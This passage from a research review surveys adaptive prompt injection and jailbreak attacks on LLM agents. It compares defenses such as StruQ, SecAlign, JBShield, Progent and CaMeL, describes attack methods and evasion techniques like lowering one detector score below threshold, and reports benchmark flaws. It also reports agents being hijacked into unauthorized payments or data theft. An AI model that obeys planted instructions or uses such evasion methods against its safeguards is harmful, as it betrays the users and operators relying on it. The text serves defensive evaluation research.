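Earlier work had broken several defenses on a smaller scale. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against prompt injection on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents that use tools. Half of the cases involved direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment, and half data theft. One agent used Vicuna-7B with a prompt explaining how to call tools. The other used Llama-3-8B trained for tool use, and only six of the defenses were suitable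 for it. The attacker had white-box access to everything, including the detectors. The final attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50 percent in all fourteen combinations of agent and defense.

Without any defense or optimization, the original attacks had succeeded in 56 percent of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent. The defended Llama agent faced stronger, optimized attacks, so the higher success rate against it doesn't show that the defenses made it more vulnerable.

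A fairer comparison uses optimized attacks in both conditions and changes only whether the optimizer took the defense into account. Zhan and colleagues did this for two defenses designed to stop optimized text, and found that both had some effect on attacks that ignored them but much less on attacks designed to get past them. One was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as most gibberish. Attacks optimized without regard to the filter succeeded in 24 percent of cases on Vicuna and 22 percent on Llama, compared with 76 and 61 percent for attacks optimized to read more naturally. The other defense paraphrased incoming text to scramble any adversarial strings. Taking the paraphrasing into account raised the ASR from 53 to 79 percent on Vicuna and from 8 to 54 percent on Llama.

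A trained detector also failed against adaptive attacks. It caught 61 percent of the original injections on each agent, but only 1 percent of the adaptive ones on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent on the Llama agent.

These models were small even by 2025 standards, and few real attackers would have white-box access to every part of a system. Zhan and colleagues also attacked each defense separately, so their results don't show how well several defenses would work together.

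Jia and colleagues found that some defenses fail even against attacks that weren't adapted to them. They retested StruQ and SecAlign (the predecessor of MetaSecAlign) on two sets of tasks, OpenPromptInjection and MMLU-PI, with many different injected instructions. The figures below are attack success values on a scale from 0 to 1, and each cell gives the OpenPromptInjection value first.

| Defense | GCG, original papers | GCG, new tasks | GCG adapted to the defense |
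|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.00 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Most of the increase in attack success against StruQ came from the change of tasks and instructions. GCG is the same generic optimizer that StruQ's designers had used, and adapting it to StruQ's special delimiters raised the success rate by only 0.12 to 0.20. The adaptation nearly doubled the attack's success rate against SecAlign on OpenPromptInjection. The tests were small, with 50 cases from OpenPromptInjection and 25 from MMLU-PI, so the rise from 0.72 to 0.88 against SecAlign on MMLU-PI amounts to four cases.

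Adapting an attack doesn't always help. Jia and colleagues also adapted a hand-written attack to SecAlign's delimiters, and its success rate on OpenPromptInjection fell slightly, from 0.06 to 0.04. They suspect that the longer text confused the model. Defenses that have withstood adaptive attacks so far may therefore have faced only weak ones.

Jia and colleagues got a worse result for Instruction Hierarchy, a training method OpenAI used in GPT-4o-mini to teach the model to rank the system's instructions above others. An existing hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks without any optimization. Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for shifts in the model's attention, took more effort to defeat. It caught every ordinary injection on OpenPromptInjection, but missed 96 percent after they optimized the separator and injected instruction against it. On MMLU-PI, it missed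 69 percent of ordinary injections and all of the adaptive ones.

By mid-2026, other groups were routinely comparing static and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defenses on AgentDojo, all of which Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. For each defense, they took the success rates of the most successful static attack and the most successful of six black-box adaptive attacks, then averaged each across the defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks reached up to 50.0 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

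He and colleagues averaged the results of static attacks over 420 cases but those of adaptive attacks over only 40, chosen from the more vulnerable ones to save computation. Some of the increase may come from that choice. They were also introducing their own defense, so they had an interest in showing that the others fail.

Their explanation of the failures is still useful, and it fits most of what Nasr and colleagues saw. All seven defenses check whether incoming text looks or behaves like an injection. The attacker controls that text and can reword it indefinitely without changing the instruction it carries. None of the seven reliably checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite.

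### Defenses that had already passed an adaptive test

Authors could respond by running their own adaptive attacks before they publish. Some already do, but it doesn't always help. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks when tested against hand-made adaptive attacks and GCG. JBShield's designers had reported a 0 percent attack success rate for a version of GCG that they modified to evade it.

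JBShield detects jailbreaks by examining a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. From these it calculates a "toxic" score *s*ₜ, which is high for harmful requests, and a "jailbreak" score *s*ⱼ, which is high for known kinds of disguise. It flags a prompt only when both are high enough:

flag if *s*ₜ ≥ *T*ₜ and *s*ⱼ ≥ *T*ⱼ.

The thresholds *T*ₜ and *T*ⱼ are set using example prompts. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds should reduce false alarms, since a prompt that is only odd or only about a harmful subject passes. But it also means an attacker can evade detection by lowering just one score below its threshold.

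Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, exploited this on Llama-3-8B with white-box access. Ordinary GCG didn't get past the detector. An attack that only suppressed refusal had an ASR of at most 6.1 percent, because JBShield caught nearly everything. They then built an attack that both suppressed refusal and lowered the toxic score. In the main setting, all of the resulting prompts exceeded JBShield's threshold for the jailbreak score, but none exceeded its threshold for the toxic score, so it flagged none of them. The ASR was 53.4 percent against the detector and 30.7 percent against JBShield's other component, which tries to steer the model back to safe behavior.

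These percentages leave out 12 of the 100 requests, for which the optimizer never produced a candidate. If those count as failed attacks, the attack beat the detector on 47 of the 100 requests. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples still left the attack success rate between 43.6 and 64.1 percent.

The original result of 0 percent showed only that one adaptive attack had failed. That attack tried to weaken the toxic score while strengthening the jailbreak score. Derya and Sunar couldn't repeat it because the original designers hadn't described it in enough detail and had released no code. As described, it was similar to the attack that worked, so the difference may lie in the added pressure against refusal or in how well each team tuned its attack.

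The same caution applies to Derya and Sunar's proposed replacement, which compares the model's internal signals at several layers with those that normal prompts produce. It caught all the prompts that had beaten JBShield. When Derya and Sunar attacked it with full knowledge of its design, they reached an ASR of only 7 percent, using 13 times as much computation. But like JBShield's original evidence, these results come from a test by the designers on one model. The new detector also misses 42 percent of prompts from PAIR, an older attack that produces natural-sounding text, though not every missed prompt would succeed against the model. The new defense by He and colleagues kept every adaptive attack below 10 percent in their own tests, but outside attackers still need to test it.

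### Defenses that have held

A few defenses have kept their low ASRs under adaptive attack, and all of them enforce a rule in ordinary code. Of these, Progent has the most evidence. Its check on each tool call is fixed code, but a language model writes the permission rules and can update them as the agent works. *Progent* (2025) attacks this weak point in three ways, one of them automated, and reports that the ASR rose only marginally.

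Narisetty and colleagues repeated the idea with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and as the author of the rules. Their hand-written adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as routine and already approved, so that the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran the whole study three times and averaged the ASRs:

| AgentDojo environment | No defense (%) | Progent, standard attack (%) | Progent, adaptive attack (%) |
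|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent clearly reduced the standard attack. The adaptive result is harder to interpret, because an attack that adapts to a defense should do at least as well as one that doesn't, and this one did worse on average. Narisetty and colleagues think the disguise made the text less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey it. They didn't run the adaptive attack with Progent switched off. If it had succeeded only 3 percent of the time without Progent, the 2.6 percent rate with Progent would be almost no evidence of the defense's effectiveness.

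The workspace row is also uninformative, because the weak agent ignored every injection there. Without it, the three averages are about 39, 6 and 4 percent. The results varied little between runs, which suggests that chance had little effect, but all three runs used the same eight user tasks from each environment, so the results might differ on other tasks. The agent also completed fewer user tasks with Progent on, and an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer chances. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of defense, but they acknowledge most of these limits and call the result a preliminary data point.

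*AutoDojo* provides stronger support because it repeatedly refined its attacks using feedback from the defended agent. On GPT-4o-mini, five defenses had kept the static attack's success rate close to zero, but AutoDojo's attacks got through all of them except Progent.

The other apparent success is the output filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, which had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An automated attacker, posing as a user, sent ten prompts per round to extract three secrets from an assistant's instructions, and built on whatever had partly worked. Defenses that relied on the model or on screening the user's input leaked nearly everything within 39 to 277 rounds. The filter, which blocked any response containing text from the instructions, leaked nothing in any of its six 500-round runs.

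The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring used much the same test. The filter searched each response for strings from the instructions, and the scoring searched whatever got through for the secrets, the assistant's name and long phrases from the same instructions. Both would have missed a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

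A second comparison in the same study supports the same conclusion. With every defense except the output filter in place, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst scored 0.10. A single exposed secret scores 0.30, so no secret leaked in plain form. The filter may therefore have had very little to stop in the runs that combined every defense.

### Stronger, or attacked less?

Rules in code should be harder to beat, since a cleverly worded email can't change what a fixed check allows. CaMeL, another defense of this kind, goes further. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that one model plans the agent's steps as a program, while a separate, isolated model reads the untrusted data and can't change the plan.

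Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defenses out of their study because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their test cases. With these defenses, the agent settles its plan before it reads the attacker's text. The researchers add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful. Five of them also helped to design CaMeL, which is a reason to want outsiders to attack it. But the team didn't exclude all of its own work, since it attacked StruQ, which one member had helped to design.

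A guarantee like CaMeL's holds only if its assumptions hold. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a multi-agent system in which an email agent's planning model reads the planted instruction directly, which lets the attacker redirect the agent and obtain private data. Progent's weak point is the model that updates its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that an attacker has to fool that model twice, once to start an update and once to shape it, but that the defense still depends on the model recognizing malicious text.

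*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that run commands on a computer. Across five agent models, with 200 cases for each combination, the researchers found no distinguishable reduction in ASR from either defense. They had adapted both systems to this setting themselves and limit their conclusion to those adaptations. The systems' rules may be a bad fit for a command line, where one permitted tool can do almost anything. Progent's low ASRs on AgentDojo evidently don't carry over to every kind of agent.

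So rules in code are probably stronger for the actions they control, and testers have also attacked them less. No one has yet tested Progent with anything like the 500 contestants and mix of methods that Nasr and colleagues used. Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written attack and no white-box optimization. They name an attack that stays within the rules as the next experiment. In such an attack, an agent allowed to pay a bill might pay it into the wrong account.

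## How much the result depends on the attacker

JBShield's original test showed that an adaptive attack can be too weak to reveal a flaw. To measure how much the attacker's strength matters, researchers have to keep the target the same and change only the attacker. Most experiments of this kind use models with no added defense, whose only protection is their training.

An early example comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST. CAISI staff attacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. In AgentDojo's office workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the user tasks, and tested them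 on others. The best new attack succeeded in 81 percent of cases.

### Attack methods

Hofer and colleagues compared two automated attack methods, GCG and TAP, on the same 80 AgentDojo task pairs. GCG is a white-box method, while TAP is a black-box search in which one language model writes the injections and a second scores the agent's responses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attacks meant to work across many tasks had an ASR of 45.2 percent with TAP and 24.1 percent with GCG. Optimizing a separate attack for each pair gave almost the same results, at 44.6 and 23.0 percent.

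So the attacker with more access did worse. Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradients with random choices in two of the environments, and the attack worked about as well. A defense reported to resist a white-box attack may therefore have been tested against a weaker attacker than someone with only a chat window.

GCG attacks built on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had picked cases where the attack worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, so the low rates were not simply due to bad attacks.

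One attack method can have the highest attack success rate while another finds more kinds of weakness. *AutoPI* (2026) compares ways of attacking one model, Qwen3.6-35B. A version that went through 132 techniques covered the most techniques of any attacker, but a version that kept refining its starting attack succeeded more often.

### Stronger attacking models

When a language model writes the attacks, the attack success rate depends heavily on which model is used. Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as TAP's attacker and changed nothing else. For attacks meant to work on many tasks, the success rate fell from 45.2 to 10.7 percent against Qwen3-4B, and from 4.7 to 0.4 percent against GPT-5.

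An attack can be weak partly because of the attacker model's own safety training. Among TAP runs that found no successful attack, GPT-5-mini, the attacker, initially produced an empty injection 37 percent of the time. It sometimes wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the instructions that followed. New instructions to the attacker cut empty injections to 2 percent, but other forms of refusal became more common.

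Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested more attackers and targets in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 artificial scenarios in which an agent carries out a task such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool with the right details, for example to log someone's blood pressure. Sixteen copies of the attacking model work in eight teams, share notes and look at each other's best attempts. Each copy may test 20 candidate attacks, so the attacker has at most 320 queries per scenario.

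Kurakin and colleagues report the share of scenarios in which the attack failed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), which is 100 percent minus that share.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries (%) | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking, 150 queries (%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries (%) | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries (%) | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, full budget (%) |
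|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from the three Flash models. It resisted 87 percent of attacks when a copy of itself attacked with 150 queries, and 66 percent at the full budget. A team with only the Flash models would have reported a perfect score. An attacker with a true ASR above about 3 percent would probably succeed at least once in 100 similar scenarios, so zero successes in 100 puts a rough upper limit on the ASR of the attacker that was used, but not on that of a better attacker.

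Kurakin and colleagues conclude that resistance falls as attackers become more capable, but most of the difference comes from Argon. The three Flash attackers did about equally well. Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for some of the same pairings, so small gaps in these results mean little.

The high ASRs also depend on the setting. The researchers gave the attacker harmless goals to test whether a model ignores planted instructions, not whether it recognizes harm. A model may be more likely to follow an instruction to log a blood pressure reading than one to send money to a stranger. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the model. With those protections on, a version of their attacker that used a different model, GLM-5.3, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 queries.

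One experiment shows that a query limit doesn't fully describe an attacker's resources. Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with 150 queries per scenario and no stored strategies, and its attack success rate was 65 percent. The rate rose to 95 percent with the same query limit when Argon could save successful strategies and use them in later scenarios.

Changing the attacker can also change which model looks safer. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves. GPT-5.4 and Gemini looked equally robust when GPT-5.4 was the attacker, with attacks succeeding in 7 of 105 trials against each. When Gemini was the attacker, attacks again succeeded in 7 trials against GPT-5.4, but in 24 against Gemini.

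### More rounds and more people

In this benchmark, each trial lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered its earlier attempts and the target's replies, while the target started a fresh session every time. Jain and colleagues scored the same 945 trials with different limits on the number of rounds:

| Rounds allowed | ASR, Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | ASR, GPT-5.4 (%) | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
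| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

A one-round test would have missed nearly every failure. This is partly because the researchers revised the benchmark's scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds. On other sets of tasks, attacks might succeed more often in the first round, and the success rate might rise less in later rounds.

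A separate control shows that the attacker's memory mattered. In three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while one that couldn't see them never succeeded, though both had 15 attempts per trial. Memory also helped the target in another experiment, where the attack success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 percent when the target could remember the earlier rounds. Evaluators therefore have to state what each side remembers in the threat model for a multi-round attack.

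*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with human attackers. In a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In nearly every scenario, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep it from revealing this in its final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

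These rates count every attempt. Contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Counting by scenario makes the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, look much worse, because contestants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results, or 35 percent.

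The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models, but no attack found on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Hofer and colleagues also failed to transfer attacks from a small model to GPT-5. These results suggest that a tester who needs a reusable list of attacks should develop them against a robust model.

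OpenAI later used scenarios from the same competition to test GPT-Red, an attacking model it had trained against many defending models at once (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Against GPT-5.1, an ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack did about as well as the human contestants. GPT-5.5 did better when it could test its attempts on the target, and GPT-Red did best.

OpenAI also trained its next model, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the competition, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. New GPT-Red attacks in the same scenarios had an ASR below 4 percent. But GPT-5.6 resisted only between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks in tests that used GPT-Red's hardest attacks or kinds of task held out of GPT-5.6's training. An attacker from outside OpenAI would be a better test of GPT-5.6, because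 the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, and *p* is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. When *p* is small, reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*p* attempts, which is 600 if *p* is 0.5 percent.

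Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when some cases are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on a tenth of the cases and no chance on the rest. The average success rate is still 1 percent per attempt, but 300 attempts on each case will break only about 10 percent of the cases.

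CAISI saw something like this when its staff repeated each of five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, the rate would have reached practically 100 percent. The competition results were similar. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. At 0.5 percent per attempt, the formula predicts that contestants would break about 80 percent of the scenarios, but they broke 35 percent. This comparison is rough because contestants could choose which scenarios to attack more often.

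The formula understates the risk when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. In Jain and colleagues' trials, the average ASR was 0.3 percent in the first round. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed in about 4.7 percent of trials, but the attackers succeeded in 11.4 percent. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker either a series of queries it could learn from or the same number of unrelated queries. The series had the higher ASR, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

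Attackers can reuse what they learn on one case in others. In the competition, one template told the agent that it was inside a simulation, and it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. A single contestant submitted all 63 versions of it. A model's failure rate before someone finds such a template can be a poor guide to its failure rate afterwards.

Two attacks with nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) per attempt can break very different shares of task pairs over several runs. Hofer and colleagues tested two versions of TAP against GPT-5. The version optimized for each task pair had an ASR of 4.5 percent, and the version optimized for many tasks at once had an ASR of 4.7 percent. Over four runs, the first version broke about 14 percent of the pairs and the second broke 30 percent.

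### Success as a function of budget

Plotting the share of cases broken within *b* queries against *b* is more informative than reporting a single ASR, which is only one point on that curve. The curve also shows whether the attack was still gaining when the tester stopped, which matters because testers often set the budget by what they can afford. Argon's ASR against itself rose from 13 percent at 150 queries to 34 percent at full budget, with no sign of leveling off. Jain and colleagues say that their curve was also still rising at round 15.

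Curves can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. In the table of rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly higher ASR than GPT-5.4 at ten rounds and a slightly lower one at fifteen, although neither gap is large enough to mean much. *Divide and Inject* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which two attack methods reached 61.4 and 32.8 percent at full budget, averaged over several models. On GPT-4.1, however, the weaker method overall led early in the search, and the other caught up only later.

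A large attack budget can also hide differences between models. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts were enough to jailbreak Qwen3-8B on every request and Llama 3.1 70B on 96 percent, and doubling the budget changed little. A test that reported only the result after twenty attempts would show that both models failed at nearly the same rate, but not how quickly each was jailbroken.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tries to capture the attacker's effort in a single number. The usual attack success rate (ASR) counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole query budget, so the proposed measure gives an attack less credit for each extra step it takes. The result depends on how steep that reduction is, and an attacker with a lot of time may not care about a few dozen queries. The curve of ASR against the number of queries lets readers apply whatever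 budget they think is realistic.

The ranking of two attacks can also depend on whether the horizontal axis measures queries, money or time. The two methods in *Divide and Inject* tested equal numbers of candidates, but the more successful one processed much longer texts, so it probably cost more per candidate.

### Which attackers should count

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of ASRs have no sound basis. A tester has to state what an ASR estimates, including which outcomes count as success, which goals the attacker pursues, the test conditions, and the counting rule. The researchers liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. On this view, the claim that a defense has "an ASR of 3 percent" has no clear meaning unless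 the paper describes the attacker.

Others worry that tests with very strong attackers measure the wrong thing. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, call adaptive testing crucial but want evaluations to focus on the attacks that real adversaries would find most attractive. In their evaluation, the attacker doesn't know the private data it is trying to steal. They expect most defenses to make attacks harder and more expensive, not impossible. If that is the aim, a defense that stops every attacker who makes fewer than 100 queries may be useful even if it fails against one who makes 300.

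Some evidence suggests that real attackers are weak. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a working browser agent had met on live websites. As written, these succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, but the average ASR rose to 78.79 percent when an automated attacker revised them using feedback from the target agent. The collection may make real attackers look weaker than they are, because it leaves out injections that escaped both the classifier and the list of telltale patterns used to find candidate pages.

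Dziemian and colleagues overstate their results when they describe them as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. They reason that their contestants had unusual advantages, since they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But attackers with those advantages can still improve, and GPT-Red later found more successful attacks than the contestants had in the same kind of scenario.

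The two views are compatible, since a paper can describe a limited attacker precisely and claim robustness only against that attacker. But the source of the limit matters. If a service blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, the limit is part of the system, and testers can check whether attackers get around it with new accounts. If the limit is only that the tester's attacking model wasn't very good, it may disappear with the next model release. Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score against the Flash models depended on the second kind of limit.

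Claims about limited attackers are also harder to support because attackers can rehearse. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot sees every answer and can try again, while someone who plants an injection may get only one chance with a particular victim and never learn what happened. But the second attacker can practice on a copy first. GPT-Red tested messages in a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

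Practice helps attackers much less if they practice on a different model from the one the target system uses. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of attacks, 67.2 percent worked again on the model they came from, but only 11.8 percent worked on the other models. A claim that attackers get only one attempt is therefore more convincing if they can't find out which model the system uses, or can't get access to that model to practice on.

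The most useful measure of success also depends on the type of attack. If an attacker wants one company's files, it is the chance of success across all the attacker's attempts, including rehearsals. Shi and colleagues are more concerned about attacks that take little effort and work on many users at once, for which the ASR of a single attempt matters more. If 10,000 agents read a web page whose injection works 1 percent of the time, it will hijack about 100 of them with only one attempt on each.

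## Flaws and reuse in the shared benchmarks

Most papers on defenses take their test cases from a few public benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of cases with code to run and score them, and it often includes ready-made attacks. Results on the same benchmark are easier to compare, but the benchmark's mistakes affect all of them, and a defense can score well by stopping only the attacks in the benchmark.

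### What the benchmarks contain

AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) test agents against prompt injection. HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | A test case | Test of success | Attacks supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | A user task paired with an attacker's goal in a simulated workplace, bank or travel agency | Code inspects the environment afterwards | Fixed messages, such as one that presents the attacker's task as important |
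| InjecAgent | A scripted tool output with an instruction to harm the user or steal data | The agent makes the attacker's tool call | The plain instruction, or an "enhanced" version that demands priority over earlier instructions |
| ASB | A task in at least two steps, such as assessing an investment | The agent calls the attacker's tool | Several templates and a combination of them |
| HarmBench | A harmful request | A trained classifier reads the answer | Code for GCG and other published attacks |
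| AdvBench | A harmful request with the opening words of a compliant answer | Varies from paper to paper | GCG, released with it |

Wang and colleagues note that all three injection benchmarks supply only template attacks. AgentDojo also lets researchers add their own attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did, so researchers who test only static attacks on AgentDojo do so partly by choice.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the version of a benchmark and how its cases are weighted. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo with 629 security cases, but *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports 949. The 320 extra cases correspond to eight more attacker goals for the 40 office workspace tasks. In that paper's tests of undefended GPT-4o, one of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in 11.6 percent of workspace cases and about 40 percent of the others. If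 the workspace rate were the same in both versions, the ASR over all cases would be 29 percent in the old version and 23 percent in the new one. The paper gives each of the four environments equal weight and reports 34 percent. A reader comparing figures calculated in these different ways might mistake the difference for the effect of a defense.

### How reuse misleads

Developers usually know which attacks a benchmark contains, and may train a defense against them. HarmBench's developers trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, an attack that tries to make a model begin its answer with set words such as "Sure, here". *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that R2D2 also resists AutoDAN fairly well, but AutoDAN aims for the same opening words. R2D2 is still vulnerable to PAIR, which depends much less on them. A paper that tested only GCG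 and AutoDAN could have presented R2D2 as robust to jailbreaks in general.

The set openings can also make a model look more robust than it is. If a model normally agrees to requests in other words, it is harder for GCG to make it begin with "Sure, here", even though the model may be just as likely to comply.

A model may also have seen the benchmark in training, and could then recognize its attack messages without being any better at resisting new ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that this didn't affect their results, because the training data of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B ended in 2023 and all three injection benchmarks appeared in 2024. This argument is reasonable for the main training data, but companies add safety training later, which could have included the benchmarks. The argument also doesn't apply to newer models.

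Finally, old attacks stop working as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system gets a near-perfect score, so the scores no longer separate good defenses from bad ones. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the static injection benchmarks reached this point for leading models during 2025. InjecAgent was nearly saturated even with GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, without any defense, InjecAgent's plain injections succeeded against that model in 8.3 percent of cases and its "enhanced" injections in only 3.8 percent, perhaps because the enhanced ones look so obviously malicious. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 69.3 and 93.0 percent, so the benchmark could still be used to compare defenses on that model.

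Attacks written by people also become less effective over time. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Outdated attacks are hard to replace because most teams keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse.

### A simple filter that scored zero

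Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed that a simple defense can do well on these benchmarks. Their main defense, the Sanitizer, is a language model with a short prompt. It reads the user's request and each tool output, removes any planted instructions unrelated to the request, and passes the rest to the agent. They didn't train it, and they used the same prompt for every benchmark. They also tested it on τ-bench, a set of customer conversations to which they added data-stealing attacks.

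| Benchmark | ASR without defense, GPT-4o (%) | ASR with Sanitizer, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| τ-bench | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, plain injections | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| ASB, combined attack | 67.5 | 16.3 |

The paper calls this perfect security on all four benchmarks, which is wrong for ASB. It attributes the remaining 16.3 percent to the fact that some of ASB's attack tools are harmless, so the filter has no reason to intervene.

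They also suspected that the benchmarks' attacks were too weak, so they built a stronger three-stage attack for AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Each stage ran only on cases where the earlier ones had failed. The first used AgentDojo's existing attack, which never got past the Sanitizer. The second used seven new templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy information, and succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases. In the third, a language model given information about the defense used feedback from the filter to revise the injection for up to ten rounds. This stage succeeded in another 17.5 percent of cases, for a total ASR of 30 percent.

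PromptArmor, another filter built on a language model, did worse. PromptArmor reported an ASR of 0.5 percent on AgentDojo, but the three-stage attack reached 75.5 percent, including 64 percent from the second stage alone. The second stage used fixed templates, so a new static list was enough to expose most of PromptArmor's weakness.

The 30 percent figure for the Sanitizer may be too high for AgentDojo as a whole, because undefended GPT-4o was more vulnerable in the Slack tasks than in the other environments. It could also be too low for a determined attacker, because the same people designed the filter and the attack.

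### Faults in the scoring

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in how AgentDojo decides whether an attacked agent has done the user's task. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the benchmark overwrites the items and amounts with the injection, so no agent could pay the bill, however well it resisted the attack. In another, the user asks the agent to send Alice a summary, and the attacker tries to make it send her a link. The code checks that Alice has exactly one new message, so an agent that sends both is marked as failing the user's task, even though Alice got the summary.

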